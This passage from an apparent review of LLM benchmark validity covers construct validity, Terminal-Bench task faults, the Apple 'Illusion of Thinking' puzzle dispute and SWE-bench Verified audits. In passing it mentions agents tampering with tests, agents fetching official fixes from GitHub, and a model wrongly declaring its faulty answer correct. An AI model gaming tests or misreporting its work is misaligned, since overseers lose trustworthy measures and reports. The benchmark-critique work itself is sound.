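Researchers can't tell from a single score which of these cases applies, so they have to look at other tests, as Cronbach and Meehl did with anxiety. Kearns (2025) does this on a large scale in an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*.

Kearns applies the same reasoning to benchmarks. Two mathematics benchmarks should correlate with each other, but if both correlate just as strongly with a history quiz, they may only measure some general ability to do well on benchmarks.

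Kearns used data on 4,395 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models that stopped taking entries in March 2025. He compared their scores on 19 groups of multiple-choice questions from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard, on subjects ranging from logical deduction to sarcasm. The correlation between the models' rankings on any two groups averaged 0.64. It was 0.93 for two groups that both involve recalling details from lists, but only 0.11 for questions about sport and puzzles about liars. Larger models tend to do better at everything, so Kearns also removed the part of each score that model size could predict, and the average correlation fell to 0.48.

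These correlations partly support the ranking defence. If skills rise and fall together across models, the model with more of the target skill will usually have more of the irrelevant skill too, so the ranking will usually be preserved. If scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, a rank correlation of 0.64 means that two randomly chosen models come in the same order on both tests about 73% of the time. With the correlation of 0.48 that remains after controlling for model size, they do so about 67% of the time. In the other pairs, roughly a quarter or a third of the total, the model with more of the target skill has less of the irrelevant one. A flawed benchmark could reverse the order of any of these pairs, though it would not reverse all of them.

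Kearns then asks how many separate abilities lie behind the 19 scores. A standard approach is the latent factor model, x = Lf + e, where x is the list of one AI model's scores, f is a shorter list of its underlying abilities, or factors, L records how strongly each score depends on each ability, and e is the part of each score specific to that test. If one benchmark has an odd answer format, the effect ends up in e and does little harm. But if every benchmark in the collection has the same odd format, skill at handling it becomes part of f and looks like an underlying ability.

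In the standard version of this model, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the scores share. That factor was moderately related to model size, and Kearns argues that it mostly stands in for size and is not a real general ability. His own version, the structured capabilities model, explicitly includes the effect of size on abilities and uses an S-shaped curve to relate abilities to scores. It split the variance more evenly, with 41%, 36% and 14% for the three largest factors. Kearns attributes much of this change to the size term, but a version with the curve and no size term produced almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), which suggests that the curve matters more. The three factors in his preferred model are still related to size.

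Kearns tested his method by hiding one group of questions at a time. He estimated each model's abilities from the other 18 groups, used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to learn how those abilities relate to the hidden scores, and predicted the hidden scores of the remaining 20%. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method that extracts abilities without allowing for test-specific error, and 3.561 for predictions from model size alone. The difference between the first two is not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it comes from a single group of questions. Abilities therefore clearly predict scores better than size alone does, but the evidence that Kearns's method improves on the existing one is weak.

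Kearns acknowledges that the study covers only contrived multiple-choice questions and that, because it is exploratory and observational, it can't show that any factor causes the scores. The sample may also hold less independent information than its size suggests, because Kearns dropped only models with incomplete results. An earlier study of the same leaderboard cut 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove redundant ones.

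Every statistical model that Kearns fits also adds the abilities together, so a surplus of one can always make up for a lack of another. None of them represents a task that needs two skills at once, such as diagnosing a fault and getting past a slow database. His data contain no such tasks either, because there is no environment to work in and the scoring program always takes the answer option to which the tested AI model assigns the highest probability. Applying the method to agentic benchmarks would need a statistical model that can multiply abilities. It would also need tests of the same capability with different harnesses and environments, because otherwise skill at coping with one particular harness would raise all the correlations and be mistaken for convergent validity.

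## What makes a task hard for the wrong reason?

A task is hard for the wrong reason when systems that have the target capability still fail it. This is usually unintentional. The task's author leaves out a fact, guesses at a time limit, or relies on a software package that later changes, and the pass rate falls even though the underlying problem is no harder.

Many accounts of these mistakes come from people who review tasks for Terminal-Bench. Bercovich (2026), in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, argues that difficulty should come from the problem and not from its surroundings. In a good task, the agent struggles to find an approach, to work out why an attempt failed, or to think before acting. Adding more images to process makes a task larger without improving it. His later guide, *Good Benchmarks* (2026), argues that model failures alone don't show that a task is hard,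 since its author can cause them by trickery or omission. Both guides are mostly one reviewer's judgement, but other researchers have measured several of the effects he describes.

### Missing facts

According to Bercovich, many task authors start with an instruction that agents can follow and then delete words until the agents fail. Suppose the web-shop task's author deletes "in the customer's time zone". The correct date could now be the customer's, the shop's or the warehouse's. If nothing in the files shows which one is meant, even an agent that diagnoses every fault has a one-in-three chance of passing. A second missing fact with two plausible values cuts that chance to one in six, though the code is no harder to repair than before.

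The verifier for the Terminal-Bench task query-optimize required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, but the instruction didn't include this requirement. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added it to the instruction and also changed the time limit. The pooled pass rate of the agents they tested fell from 50.0% to 43.3%. So the omission, though a fault, probably wasn't why most of the failing agents failed.

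Other disagreements between instruction and verifier cost far more. Buchanan and colleagues found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, repaired them, and published each task's pass rate before and after. Averaging those rates by type of fault gives this picture:

| Fault | Tasks | Average pass rate before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and verifier disagree (half of these tasks had another fault too) | 16 | 29% | 54% |
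| Environment or resource limits only | 4 | 36% | 41% |
| Changed outside dependencies only | 8 | 45% | 40% |

The first row mixes two problems, because it includes verifiers that rejected work satisfying the instruction as written. The repairs also overlap. The score on caffe-cifar-10 rose from 5.0% to 69.2%, but its repair changed the instruction, environment, tests, time limit, memory and processors, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

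People disagree about how to repair such a mismatch. Bercovich thinks that tightening the instruction is usually simpler, because verifiers are the hard part to write. Buchanan and colleagues more often loosened the verifier, reasoning that stating its requirements in the instruction can give away part of the solution. The better choice depends on what the instruction leaves out. Telling the agent which folder to save a file in gives away nothing worth testing, but telling it which time zone the dates should use might, if working that out from the shop's records is part of the job.

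### Knowledge that only the author has

A task author can also leave out a fact without noticing, because the reference solution already contains it. Bercovich describes a task about cleaning up invoices. The author invents misspelt names and writes a solution that matches them by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one word into another. The solution catches every misspelling, but the author could just as easily have invented misspellings it would miss. An agent that chooses a different, equally sensible matching rule may fail on these invoices.

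Running the reference solution won't reveal the problem, because the person who wrote it also chose the typos. Bercovich therefore wants a reference solution to start with commands whose output would lead an agent to the fault, and only then make repairs. The author's seven-line repair in the web-shop task edits the right lines without first looking for them, so it shows that the verifier accepts the repair but not that an agent could find those lines from the instruction and files.

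### Should a task spell out what experts know?

People who write scientific tasks sometimes leave facts out on purpose, because knowing them is part of the expertise. In *Hard Benchmarks Should Not Become Coding Tricks*, Wu defends this practice with a plant-physiology task in which the agent has to model how a leaf photosynthesises and opens its pores. Wu had a coding agent test the task's fairness by changing constants and equations in the reference solution. Some of the changes were scientifically defensible, but the verifier rejected several of the results by a wide margin. The coding agent concluded that solving the task meant guessing the author's choices.

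Wu objected that an instruction containing every equation and constant leaves only programming, which current agents do very well. A scientist has to know which equation applies and where to find its parameters, and an agent with internet access can look them up. But Wu also accepted that an expert who reasons correctly must be able to pass. The proposed compromise was to name the family of models, which is recognised in the literature, and clarify whether the light measurements could go straight into the model, but leave out the constants. Wu's general rule is to give just enough context to make the target unique.

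Bercovich has often seen reviewers complain that a task is underspecified and task authors reply that the missing detail is standard in the field. He borrows a rule from Wikipedia that the author must cite an authoritative source. He also suggests adding the disputed detail to the task. If the task goes from very hard to very easy, it was testing a one-sentence fact.

The citation rule defends well against conventions that exist only in the task author's head, but it can't settle a case like Wu's alone, because a field can have several respectable conventions. A source for one set of constants doesn't show that a different set is wrong. The task author also needs to meet Wu's uniqueness condition by showing that the instruction picks out the cited convention. It is not yet clear whether naming the model family is enough, since Wu proposes rerunning the agents but reports no results.

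### Convoluted output formats

Bercovich uses "clerical difficulty" for failures caused by the form of an answer. An agent might put a dollar sign in a field where the verifier expects a plain number, or wrap a list in an extra layer of labels. When the task author devotes more of the instruction to format, the agent has more chances to make such mistakes and the pass rate depends less on the work behind the answer, so in Bercovich's view the task measures format compliance.

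In discussing verifiers that compare strings, Zhu and colleagues count failure to follow a stated format as a true failure. They note that real users often specify a format too. A payment program that expects a number may well crash on "$40", so an agent that writes "$40" has not done what the user asked.

The two positions are compatible. Zhu and colleagues ask whether the verifier should reject the answer, and it should. Bercovich asks what the rejection shows about the agent. He agrees that models should get formatting right every time, but he doesn't think Terminal-Bench is meant to measure that. If a tenth of an agent's correct calculations fail over punctuation, its score for "mathematical ability" will be a tenth too low, even though every rejection was justified. The same results would be informative on a benchmark of how reliably agents pass data to other programs.

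Neither side defends grading answers on a format that the instruction doesn't state. Zhu and colleagues' checklist requires tasks to specify the answer format, and they cite work by Kydlíček and Gandenberger in which implicit assumptions about format caused an underestimate of 5.3%.

### Limits on time, memory and permissions

Bercovich considers a task unfair if its author restricts memory without telling agents, and they assume normal working conditions. An agent can choose a sound method and still fail because the memory limit stops it halfway.

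Anthropic measured the effect of resource limits by running Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same Claude model and harness under six resource settings. The strictest setting stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources for its task, and the loosest had no cap. From the strictest setting to the loosest, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5% and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points.

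As the limit increased, errors fell before the success rate rose. Raising the limit to three times the recommendation cut errors to 2.1%, but the success rate stayed within the noise because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by only another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4, because agents could now use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages.

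In the task bn-fit-modify, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some AI models start by installing a standard set of data-science packages, and under tight memory limits they run out of memory before writing any solution code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and are unaffected. The memory limit therefore lowers some models' scores more than others', and irrelevant difficulty can reverse a ranking when its effect is uneven in this way.

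Time limits can have larger effects. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of the failed trials on their repaired version, Terminal-Bench 2.1, timed out. They then gave some agents up to 32 times the original limit. At the normal limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher with OpenAI's Codex harness than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's own baseline harness. The extra time closed most of that gap. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, it reduced the gap from 30 points to 5. So most of the apparent difference in ability between the two set-ups was a difference in speed. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) removed the time and memory limits from Terminal-Bench 2, and pass rates rose by roughly 5–10% across models.

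Telling agents about a time limit doesn't always help. Bercovich reports that when Terminal-Bench contributors told agents how many minutes were left, the agents behaved irrationally near the end. Terminal-Bench 4.0 instead gives every task eight hours, and its maintainers say leading models now rarely or never run out of time. This makes the score a better measure of whether an agent can do the work at all, but a worse measure of whether it can do the work quickly enough to be useful.

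Restricted permissions similarly lower pass rates, since the agent spends its time getting access instead of solving the problem. Bercovich generally prefers to give agents unrestricted access. However, an agent with full control of the container can more easily tamper with the test, so it may pass without solving the problem.

### The harness

The harness can also add difficulty, for example by cutting off a long response or offering tools that a model handles badly. An agent's score then depends partly on how well its model works with the harness.

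Some published score differences between harnesses are large. *SpatialBench* (2025), a benchmark of biological data analysis, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4%, 48.1% and 61.7% with three harnesses. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, notes that GPT-5's score on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard ranges from 33.9% to 49.6% depending on the harness.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven harnesses on 274 general office and software tasks with each of ten models. For nine of the models, mean scores with the best and worst harnesses differed by between 5.0 and 9.5 points. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 39.2 points, from 65.1 with OpenCode to 25.9 with Goose.

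The smaller gaps are hard to interpret because each combination ran only once per task. The unchanged reruns that Bjarnason and colleagues collected had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points. With that much noise, the highest and lowest scores among seven identical harnesses would typically differ by about 4 points. So a 5-point gap could be mostly chance, but a 39-point gap could not.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared the effect of swapping the harness with that of rerunning the same one, using seven models in three widely used harnesses on SWE-bench Verified. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. There were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set of easier tasks, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points; some of the model's responses hit the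 output limit, and OpenCode did not continue them. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode led the simplest harness by 14 points.

Other recent comparisons also show that a harness's effect depends on the model. In *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), one harness trailed the best by 10.3 points with one model and by 2.1 with another. *SWE-Serve* (2026), which covers 53 tasks on software for running AI models, found no benefit from each developer's own harness. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 75.5% with a minimal harness, compared with 73.6% and 69.8% respectively with their developers' harnesses.

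The evidence suggests that swapping one mature harness for another usually has little effect on a model's score, but that a harness that suits the model badly can lower it by many points. Installing the harness poorly can lower it even more. Liu and Han cite an earlier study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

### Unstable services and dependencies

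A task that relies on a live website or a package without a fixed version can change after its release. An agent may then fail because a download no longer works or a site blocks its requests. Zhu and colleagues give the example of WebArena, whose simulated websites limited the rate of requests and so blocked agents that were otherwise on track.

In Terminal-Bench 2.0, Buchanan and colleagues found 12 tasks that outside changes had damaged. In eight of them this was the only fault, and repairing it did not generally raise the pass rate, which fell in six tasks, stayed the same in one and rose in one. Most of these differences are small enough to be noise. A likely explanation is that the outside changes broke the reference solution, which follows a fixed script, while agents could often find another package version or method. In the task overfull-hbox, a broken environment had left the verifier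 without a correct answer to compare against, so it accepted bad work. The pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the repair.

Cutting off the internet avoids these problems but causes others. OpenCode downloads part of its search tool the first time it runs, so Liu and Han had to install that part in advance for their offline tests. They worked offline because, in early runs with web access, the agent had fetched the official fix from GitHub, the site that hosts the code, in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen trials.

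### Misleading puzzles

An author can also make agents fail by planting false clues. In the web-shop task, a false comment in the code might attribute the wrong dates to the payment system. An agent that believes the comment wastes its twenty minutes there. Bercovich distinguishes this trickiness from real difficulty, giving relativity as an example of something really hard. He is also suspicious when many agents reach the same wrong answer, though he adds that this is sometimes fine.

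False clues occur in real work. Programmers leave outdated comments in code, and intruders try to hide their tracks. A planted false clue is fair if the benchmark's stated purpose is to test how agents weigh conflicting evidence and the files contain enough evidence to show that the clue is false. Without that evidence, the agent can only guess which clue the author meant it to trust.

### Many easy parts

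Almost any task becomes hard if it has enough easy steps, because an agent's small errors add up, as do the environment faults described earlier. If an agent completes each of n independent steps with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result, its chance of success is pⁿ. An agent that succeeds at 98% of steps completes a 50-step task only about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). A single problem that the agent solves 36% of the time would give the same score for a very different reason.

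Long tasks also magnify small differences. If the agent's success rate per step rises from 98% to 99%, its score on the 50-step task rises from 36% to 61%. Someone who saw only the two scores might think the agent had learned to solve a new class of problem.

The formula underestimates success when agents can correct their own errors. If an agent notices and repairs a fraction r of its errors, its success rate per step becomes p + (1 − p)r. With p = 0.98 and r = 0.5, the success rate per step rises to 0.99, which halves the error rate.

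Failures on different parts of a task are often not independent. Harness-Bench divides its 300 tasks into 1,408 separately scored parts, about 4.7 per task. The mean score is 64.3%, and 25.6% of attempts get every part right. If each part had an independent 64.3% chance of passing, about 13% of attempts would be perfect. This comparison is rough because the parts carry different weights, but it suggests that failures cluster in certain tasks or attempts.

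Bercovich accepts long tasks when the task's author wants to test coordination between their parts. One sign of this is that the parts depend on one another. In a Harness-Bench task about collecting documents, a person sends a revised CV, which replaces the old one, while a declaration sent earlier remains valid. With one harness, GPT-5.6 Luna downloaded only the CV, recorded the declaration as missing, and sent the person an unnecessary reminder. Its records were consistent but wrong. Scoring the download, the register and the reminder as separate tasks would hide that the missed download caused the later errors.

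A task made of fifty unrelated spelling corrections mainly tests whether the agent makes even one mistake in fifty attempts. Scoring each correction separately would be more informative. Similarly, when an agent meets 90 subgoals and misses 5, Bercovich asks whether those 5 are the hard ones and whether the task could consist of them alone.

It isn't always easy to tell which kind of task one has. Bercovich's favourite among his own submissions asked an agent to install Windows XP inside a simulated computer. The agent had to supply dozens of settings, and if it missed one, a window that needed a human click would appear and end the attempt. If the task is meant to test managing a long technical process, most of this difficulty belongs in it, because every setting served a single installation and the agent had to follow its progress for up to an hour and restart the machine at the right moment.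 A critic could still call the work clerical.

### How the target capability decides what is irrelevant

Whether any of these obstacles is irrelevant depends on the capability the benchmark is meant to measure, as with the slow database in the web-shop task. For example, leaving out physical constants is unfair in a test of programming but reasonable in a test of finding and applying scientific literature, as long as the literature settles which constants to use.

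To resolve disputes about whether a task is hard for the wrong reason, benchmark designers have to define the capability they are measuring fairly precisely. "Ability to work at a command line" doesn't settle whether an agent should be expected to notice that memory is short. They also need to define the capability before they see the results, or they can defend any obstacle by adding it to the definition.

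Some faults add difficulty that is irrelevant under any sensible definition of what the task is meant to measure. If the instruction and files support three readings equally well and the verifier accepts only one, no amount of skill would let an agent choose correctly every time. Skill also can't help when an essential website is offline for the whole attempt and the agent has no other source for what it needs.

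## What happened when impossible puzzles were scored as reasoning failures?

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that leading reasoning models, language models trained to write out their reasoning at length before answering, fail completely once a puzzle gets large enough. They checked each answer with a simulator that replayed it move by move, so a careless verifier can't explain the result, but some of the puzzles had no solution.

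### Puzzles with an adjustable size

Shojaee and colleagues wanted to vary difficulty while keeping everything else fixed. Ordinary mathematics benchmarks don't allow this, and models may have seen their questions in training. The researchers therefore chose four puzzles whose rules don't change as their size, n, increases.

| Puzzle | Aim | What n counts | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | Disks | 2ⁿ − 1 |
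| Checker Jumping | Swap the red and blue checkers in a row that has one empty square | Checkers of each colour | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| Blocks World | Restack blocks in a given order, moving only the top ones | Blocks | Roughly proportional to n |
| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents across a river in a small boat | Actor–agent pairs | 11 for three pairs |

Each model had to write out the full list of moves without running any code. It could produce up to 64,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The researchers analysed 25 answers per model at each puzzle size. The simulator carried out the moves in order. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, it checked that the named disk was on top of its peg and would not land on a smaller one. An answer failed if it contained even one illegal move or ended in the wrong position, but it could pass with more moves than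 necessary.

All the reasoning models became less accurate as n grew, until their accuracy was close to zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks almost every time, but the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. Near that point they also wrote shorter reasoning, although they were well below their output limits. Putting a solution procedure in the prompt barely helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning, and that current approaches may be running into fundamental barriers.

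Some of the most striking failures were in River Crossing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make 31 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but it failed a crossing with three pairs, which needs only 11 moves, and made a mistake as early as the fourth move.

### Why six pairs can't cross in a boat for three

The agents in River Crossing are talent agents who want to steal each other's clients, so an actor can't be with another actor's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat can't travel empty. Shojaee and colleagues used a two-person boat for up to three actor-agent pairs and a three-person boat for more.

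A boat for two can get at most three pairs across, a boat for three at most five, and a boat for four or more any number of pairs. The case of six pairs and a boat for three shows why there is a limit. Whenever there are agents on both banks, every actor must be with their own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs.

The six agents can't all cross at once, so at some point they have to split up. The boat takes at most three of them, which leaves at least three pairs waiting, and somebody has to bring the boat back. If all the agents who crossed return, the split is undone. The only other legal choice is for one complete pair to return, and then at least four pairs are waiting. The boat can't carry four agents, but it can take one pair over, which leaves at least three pairs waiting again. This repeats forever, so the last agents never get across.

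With five pairs, the first split can leave two pairs behind. One pair then brings the boat back, and the three agents on that bank cross together. The whole crossing takes 11 trips. With a boat that holds four, two pairs can cross and one pair can return, as many times as needed.

Any list of moves for six pairs and a three-person boat must therefore break a rule or leave somebody behind. The simulator correctly rejects every list, so a flawless planner would score zero, just like a program that prints random names. On a graph, these zeros look the same as a collapse in reasoning, and even a perfect verifier can't fix this because the fault is in the task.

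The best response would have been to explain that no solution exists. But Shojaee and colleagues asked how the group should cross, required a list of moves, and analysed only answers in that format, so a model that correctly wrote "this is impossible" could not have passed.

The record of where each answer first broke a rule is a little more informative. Leaving an actor with a rival agent on the fourth trip is a mistake whether or not the puzzle has a solution. However, a model that attempts a complete answer to an impossible puzzle has to break a rule somewhere, so even this record must be interpreted carefully.

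### The comment and its authorship

The best-known objection came in a short paper, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). RCR Wireless first attributed it to Anthropic in *Anthropic fires back*, then issued a correction saying that the paper listed its lead author as "C. Opus, Anthropic", meaning the AI model Claude Opus, alongside Alex Lawsen of Open Philanthropy, a funding organisation. The paper's revised version names only Lawsen. In a footnote, he explains that he thought Claude deserved to be first author but that the paper repository's policies forbid it, and in the acknowledgements he credits Claude with most of the writing.

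Lawsen later said that his comment was a joke. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes him as saying he had intended "obvious satire" and realised he had "messed up" when a researcher told him that they regularly review conference submissions of about the same quality. The Decoder also reports that he never meant it as a genuine rebuttal and that it was full of errors. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, treats this as a reason to dismiss the comment, and maintains that Apple's finding is basically correct. But the comment is right that six pairs cannot cross the river, whatever Lawsen's motives were.

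It goes too far in claiming that models got zero for "correctly recognizing unsolvable problems". Lawsen gives no example of a model doing so.

### Were the answers too long?

Lawsen's other main objection is that long Tower of Hanoi answers exceed the models' output limit. The first version assumed that a model rewrites its whole list of moves after every step. At ten tokens per move, seven disks would then need about 81,000 tokens, which is over the limit, and seven is close to where the models began to fail. Commenters pointed out that models usually write the list only once, and Lawsen accepts this in the revised version. Twelve disks then take about 41,000 tokens, and only answers for 13 or more disks exceed the limit. He also admits that the first version claimed to use five tokens per move while its formulas used ten.

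That correction removes most of the objection's force, because the collapse came well before 12 disks. Lawsen now argues that models choose to stop early, and cites an output posted on Twitter in which a model wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". This does happen, but it would leave an unfinished list of moves, which doesn't fit the errors that Shojaee and colleagues describe in the current version of their paper. With eight disks, a solution takes 255 moves, and the first illegal move typically comes at around the 40th.

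Lawsen also describes a kind of argument, made by other researchers, that applies the rule for tasks with many easy steps to the tokens of a long answer. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it writes T tokens perfectly with probability pᵀ. For T = 10,000, this is just under 37% with p = 0.9999 and below 0.005% with p = 0.999. Lawsen rejects this kind of argument because it assumes that models can't recognise and adapt to their own limitations.

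The calculation relies on other doubtful assumptions. Errors may not be independent, a stray space need not ruin an answer, and a reasoning model can check its moves before giving the final list. Nobody measured p = 0.9999, which is only an illustrative value. At ten tokens per move, the ten-disk puzzle takes roughly 10,000 tokens. With the same p, 77% of eight-disk answers should be perfect, but Shojaee and colleagues report 18.2% for DeepSeek-R1. Matching that figure would require a p of about 0.9993.

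With this lower value, the formula gives 43% for seven disks and 3% for nine, and DeepSeek-R1's accuracy did collapse at nine. A small, constant error rate can therefore look like a sudden loss of ability, because each extra disk doubles the length of the answer. But it can't explain the River Crossing failures, because eleven crossings take only about a hundred tokens, and a model with the same error rate would get them all right more than 90% of the time.

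Models normally choose each token partly at random. Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule this out as a source of such errors by turning the randomness off for DeepSeek-R1. The model then collapsed at eight disks instead of nine, so randomness wasn't the main cause. But a model can still make mistakes when its choices aren't random. Without randomness, it also gives nearly the same answer every time, so the experiment amounts to little more than one trial per puzzle size.

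### Knowing the method and carrying it out

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reports "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, but says he couldn't afford enough trials for a reliable statistic. The result suggests that the models knew the method, but it doesn't show that they could have worked it out themselves, since the program is a textbook exercise and probably in their training data.

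Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test whether a model can carry out many logical steps itself, much as a teacher might ask for an integral by hand when software could do it. Lawrence Chan, quoted by The Decoder, asks why anyone should judge the language model alone when even ordinary chatbots come with tools for running code. They disagree about which capability to measure. Long lists of moves are a relevant difficulty if the test is of carrying out steps unaided, but much of that difficulty is clerical if the test is of solving planning problems by any available means.

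Shojaee and colleagues ran an experiment with a solution procedure in the prompt. For the Tower of Hanoi, this left the models with only the steps to carry out, which seems to favour their case. But the procedure they supplied for Checker Jumping tries each possible move and backs out of dead ends. A model following it still has to search for the solution, so its failure is weaker evidence of whether it can follow instructions.

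A smaller objection concerns Blocks World, where the prompt asks for the shortest solution but the simulator accepts any valid one. Finding the shortest is much harder in general, as Lawsen notes, so a model that followed the prompt may have spent effort on something that earned no credit. Nobody in this exchange measured how much difference that made.

### What Apple's researchers changed

In the current version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues limit River Crossing to fewer than six pairs and the Tower of Hanoi to at most 12 disks. They explain that larger crossings work best with a four-person boat, which changes the puzzle's structure and makes it less suitable for testing planning. They don't say outright that the instances they removed were impossible, but they argue that removing them leaves the main finding intact because most models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs.

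That reply is strong within its scope, because three pairs can cross in a boat for two and the answer is short, so the simulator's verdict shows a real failure to solve the puzzle. A transcript in the paper's appendix shows Claude 3.7 Sonnet failing with only two pairs, even though the prompt included a valid solution for two pairs as an example of the answer format. The model wrongly flagged legal moves as violations three times, missed a real violation, and then said its answer was correct. A single transcript can't show how often this happened, but neither impossibility nor length explains this failure.

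The reply does less for the broader claim about fundamental barriers, since failing at three pairs might be a weakness of those particular models.

### Rerunning only the solvable puzzles

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only crossings that have a solution. They tried two to 100 pairs with boats for two, three and four people, and ran each combination ten times. The model had little trouble with the boat for two, so it could solve the three-pair puzzle that most of the earlier models had failed. It also reliably solved the crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, especially with five pairs.

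These results show that the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty. A hundred pairs can cross in 197 trips by repeatedly sending two pairs over and one back. Five pairs in a boat for three need only 11 trips, but few sequences of trips work. The problem also affects the range that Shojaee and colleagues kept. Their boat holds one more person starting at four pairs, so four pairs can cross in nine trips, two fewer than three pairs need.

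The experiment by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues doesn't establish their claim that the original River Crossing failures "hinge upon testing unsolvable configurations", because the earlier models also failed on solvable crossings and the new success came from a different model. In their discussion, they also treat crossings with more than five pairs and a three-person boat as long but manageable, which contradicts the solvability condition they state.

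Their Tower of Hanoi experiment is better evidence about answer length. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each new request from the position it had reached, so no single answer was long. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns struggled from only four disks, often moving back and forth without breaking any rules. So the output limit can't be the whole explanation. Small errors could still explain the failures, because splitting the answer into parts doesn't reduce the number of moves that have to be right.

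### Which conclusions survived, and what later models do

The failures on short, solvable crossings still stand as findings about the models that Shojaee and colleagues tested. The models' trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks also stands, and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found it with another model too. The zeros on the impossible crossings, those with six or more pairs, are not evidence of anything. The claim of a fundamental barrier was always the least secure, and the essay *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* advises against changing one's mind much because of the Shojaee paper alone, since there is so much earlier work on both sides.

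*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including newer ones, on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. A program again checked every answer. In River Crossing, most models often collapsed from the second level onwards, but Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro held up at every level. In the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got through the fourth level. GPT-5 Pro lasted longest at Checker Jumping, but every model had collapsed by the top levels. No model solved the fifth level of a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs.

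The limits therefore moved as models changed, at least for some puzzles, but a model that did well on one puzzle didn't necessarily do well on another. These results are for models from 2025, so they don't show the limits of current ones.

A sudden collapse in performance is weak evidence of pattern matching. Utsho and colleagues think it suggests pattern matching because real algorithmic reasoning should get worse gradually. But their own formula for long solutions, which has the same form as pᵀ, predicts a steep fall in the Tower of Hanoi even for a model that applies the right method at every size and makes occasional mistakes.

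Their checking programs aren't all exact, either. The one for Checker Jumping accepts a jump over a checker of the same colour, which the rules forbid. This fault is in the verifier, while the one in Apple's River Crossing was in the puzzle.

Utsho and colleagues state when their water-jug puzzle has a solution, but their definition of River Crossing includes no such condition. If the checking program correctly accepts a complete crossing from any model, that instance has a solution, so other models' failures on it can't be due to impossibility. If every model fails, we can't rule out impossibility from the scores alone.

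## How many failures on coding, security and mathematics benchmarks are the task's fault?

A short proof settles whether six pairs can cross a river in a boat that holds three, but most benchmark tasks allow no such proof. Auditors instead have to read the instruction, the tests and the failed attempts, and judge whether competent work could have passed. Several groups have audited whole benchmarks this way and found faults in a fifth to two-fifths of the tasks. It is harder to say how many failures those faults explain, because a system might have failed a faulty task even without the fault.

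### The audits of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tasks come from the history of open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of an issue, which is a user's bug report or feature request, and the code as it was before a developer resolved the issue. The verifier runs tests that the agent never sees. These tests come from the developer's pull request, the set of changes that resolved the issue.

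Developers write such tests to confirm one particular repair, and other good repairs may fail them. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. In the issue, a function ignores its "copy" option, but the test passes only if the code warns that the option is obsolete, in wording that the developers settled on in a discussion the agent can't read. To remove tasks like this, OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 tasks, with three people per task, and discarded the 68.3% in which any of the three saw a severe problem. OpenAI thought this filter was probably too strict, and drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from what remained.

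By early 2026 progress on those 500 had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, OpenAI researchers took the 138 problems that the o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every issue they raised. They found material faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow because they enforced implementation details that the description leaves open. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide because they also checked functions the description doesn't mention. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

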